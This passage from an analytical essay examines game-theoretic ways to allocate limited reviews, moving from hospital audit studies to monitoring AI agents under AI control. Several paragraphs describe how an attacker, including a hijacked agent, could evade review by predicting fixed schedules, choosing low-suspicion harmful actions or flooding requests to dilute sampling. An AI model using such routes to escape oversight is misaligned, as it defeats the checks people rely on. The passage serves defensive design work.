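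Their policy caps the number of reviews each type can use. The officers work through the types in an order drawn at random, using probabilities calculated for the different orders. Finding the exact best policy is impractical for large problems, so Yan and colleagues used a search that tries only some of the possible caps. On a small invented problem, the search came within 1% of the best result after checking about 2.5% of the possibilities.

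They then simulated the snooping. They drew 50 employees and 50 patients from the logs and let each employee choose the patient whose record was most worth opening, given the audit policy. A successful violation was worth between 10 and 27, depending on the type of alert it set off. Getting caught cost 15, and each attempt cost 1. They compared their policy with three simpler ones at budgets of 10 to 100 reviews:

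| Policy | What the officers do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated | use calculated caps and a calculated random order | smallest loss at every budget; no loss from 90 reviews up |
| Random caps | set the caps at random, then find the best order for them | usually the best of the three simpler policies |
| Random order | use the calculated caps, but pick any order at random | much larger loss, except at a budget of 20 |
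| Highest benefit first | finish the most valuable type, then go on to the next | very poor |

The last policy, which many people would try first, fails because employees can predict it. The four most valuable types produced about 91 alerts a day, so even a budget of 100 would usually leave few reviews for the other three. An employee who stuck to those three would almost never get caught, and could still gain up to 11 per violation after the cost of the attempt. Yan and colleagues found the same weakness in a second test, on 1,000 credit card applications.

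This study used real alert counts but hypothetical snoopers and motives. Yan and colleagues concede that they chose the payoffs ad hoc and don't know how sensitive the results are to them. They assumed that every employee was willing to break the rules, knew the policy and responded perfectly to it. They also scored the policies with the same model they had used to calculate their own, so their policy was almost bound to score best. Their finding that the fixed order fails is more convincing, because it assumes only that employees can work out which alerts nobody reads. Yan's later dissertation, *Game Theoretic Approaches for Intelligent Auditing*, allows for attackers with different goals and imperfect judgment, and reports that the game-theoretic policies still did better than existing methods.

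Some police forces and security agencies already schedule their work this way. *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2009) describes ARMOR, a program that the airport began using in August 2007 to randomise road checkpoints and dog patrols. Staff can override its schedule when they have to. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the US Coast Guard and the Federal Air Marshals have used similar programs, and that such work has saved the government over $100 million.

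Kim, Choo and colleagues propose using the same methods to assign people and models to review AI systems. Researchers in AI control, who look for safeguards that limit harm even if a model is working against its users, also have to decide how to allocate limited review. An airport has a known list of terminals, but the ways an AI system can fail are open-ended and change quickly, so Kim, Choo and colleagues expect that defenders will have to learn the payoffs as they go.

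### Simple rules

Few companies will solve a game before they assign each day's reviews. They are more likely to use one of a few simple rules.

The most common rule is to review the actions with the highest scores first. The score may be a classifier's estimate of how suspicious an action looks, or a severity level set in advance. This rule is easy to use because it requires only a ranking. But severity alone is a poor guide, according to research cited in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of how security teams choose which alerts to investigate. And attackers who rehearse on the same product can look for harmful actions that get low suspicion scores.

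Ranking by expected harm requires more information, because the company multiplies the chance that an action is harmful by the damage it would do. Suppose one push in 50 does 2 units of damage, and one database deletion in 1,000 does 10. The expected harm is 0.04 for a push and 0.01 for a deletion, so a reviewer with time for only one should read the push. But if the push takes five times as long to read, the deletion should come first, because reviewing it prevents more expected harm per minute.

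This is a good rule for mistakes, because an agent doesn't misread its instructions more often when nobody is checking. *Minimal Oversight* (2026) analyses such a case, with no attacker, and recommends concentrating reviews where they improve the work most. The rule is unreliable against attackers, because they can cause many more of the deletions that used to be rare.

Random sampling requires no estimates, only a complete list of actions, including those inside the boundary. But it uses many reviews on routes that hardly matter. A mixed approach uses most of the reviews on the highest-ranked actions and the rest on randomly chosen ones.

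Two cases using the invented routes illustrate how the rules compare. In the first, the company must guard A and B and knows what both are worth. In the second, it must guard B and C but ranks B first because it wrongly believes that C is harmless. The mixture gives 80% of the reviews to the top-ranked route and assigns the other 20% randomly between the two routes, with equal probability.

| Rule | Attacker's gain with A and B | Attacker's gain with B and C |
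|---|---|---|
| Always review the top-ranked route | 2 | 3 |
| Random, with equal chances | 5 | 1.5 |
| Mixture of 80% and 20% | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| Game solution, using the company's beliefs | 1.67 | 3 |
| Game solution, using the true values | 1.67 | 1.2 |

The mixture does nearly as well as the game solution when the company's beliefs are right, and slightly better when they are wrong. A larger random share would be safer against wrong beliefs but would let the attacker gain more when they are right. With half of the reviews drawn at random, the attacker's gain would be 2.5 in the first case and 2.25 in the second. The game solution does not protect against a false belief, because it assigns no reviews to a route the company values at zero.

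For agents, a mixture seems most sensible, because the company faces both mistakes and attackers. It can spend most of its reviews on the actions with the highest expected harm and choose the rest at random. For the random reviews, it should first pick a kind of action and then an action of that kind. Otherwise nearly all of them would go to file edits and test runs, because there are so many of those.

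### Unknown values and hidden patterns

A company can rarely find out what each route is worth to an attacker. *Randomization to Reduce Terror Threats at Large Venues* (2025) names this as a reason why such games are hard to use in practice. The company can use its own losses instead. If it would lose 10 from a leak through A and 2 from a leak through B, reviewing A and B with probabilities 5/6 and 1/6 limits its average loss to 1.67 per attack, whichever route the attacker chooses. This may be more cautious than necessary, since the attacker might have no interest in A. The company can also misjudge its losses. If it would actually lose 4 from a leak through B, the same probabilities allow an average loss of 3.33 per attack.

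Hiding the pattern of reviews from attackers makes only a limited difference to how reviews should be allocated. An attacker who can't see the pattern might simply go for the biggest prize, A, and a company that always reviewed A would then stop every attack. But this works only until attackers notice that A always fails, which an automated attacker could discover in a few attempts. Kim, Choo and colleagues therefore treat the well-informed attacker as a cautious assumption, since a policy that holds up against partial leaks should also hold up in easier conditions.

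Under the best random policy, knowing the probabilities doesn't help the attacker, because A and B both yield 1.67. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026) confirms this in tests on computer networks. Whenever one side's gain was the other side's loss, the attacker did equally well with and without seeing the defender's probabilities. But the attacker does gain by learning the outcome of a draw before acting. The program that picks actions for review therefore has to run where agents can't read or influence it, and it shouldn't follow a fixed schedule.

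An attacker can also defeat a random policy by flooding it with requests. If reviewers read 10 of the day's 50 requests to a certain host, each request has a 20% chance of review. A hijacked agent that sends 450 more harmless requests cuts this to 2%. Yan and colleagues assumed that hospital employees wouldn't manipulate the number of alerts, which is reasonable for busy employees but not for software that can send a request every second. *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* assumes a much stronger attacker, who knows the policy, the current alerts and the past investigations, and recommends a random policy that changes with the state of the queue. Limiting how many such requests an agent can make each day would be simpler, and would stop the flood before it reached the reviewers.

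The invented example also assumes a reviewer who recognises every attack. If the reviewer's recall is $r$, reviewing A with probability $p$ leaves the attacker $10(1 - rp)$ from that route. When recall is below 80%, A remains the attacker's better route even if the company reviews it every time, so the company has no reason to review B. With the 13.6% recall of Anthropic's paid testers, the best allocation would still leave the attacker 8.64. With the 89% recall of the classifier in the same experiment, it would leave 1.85.
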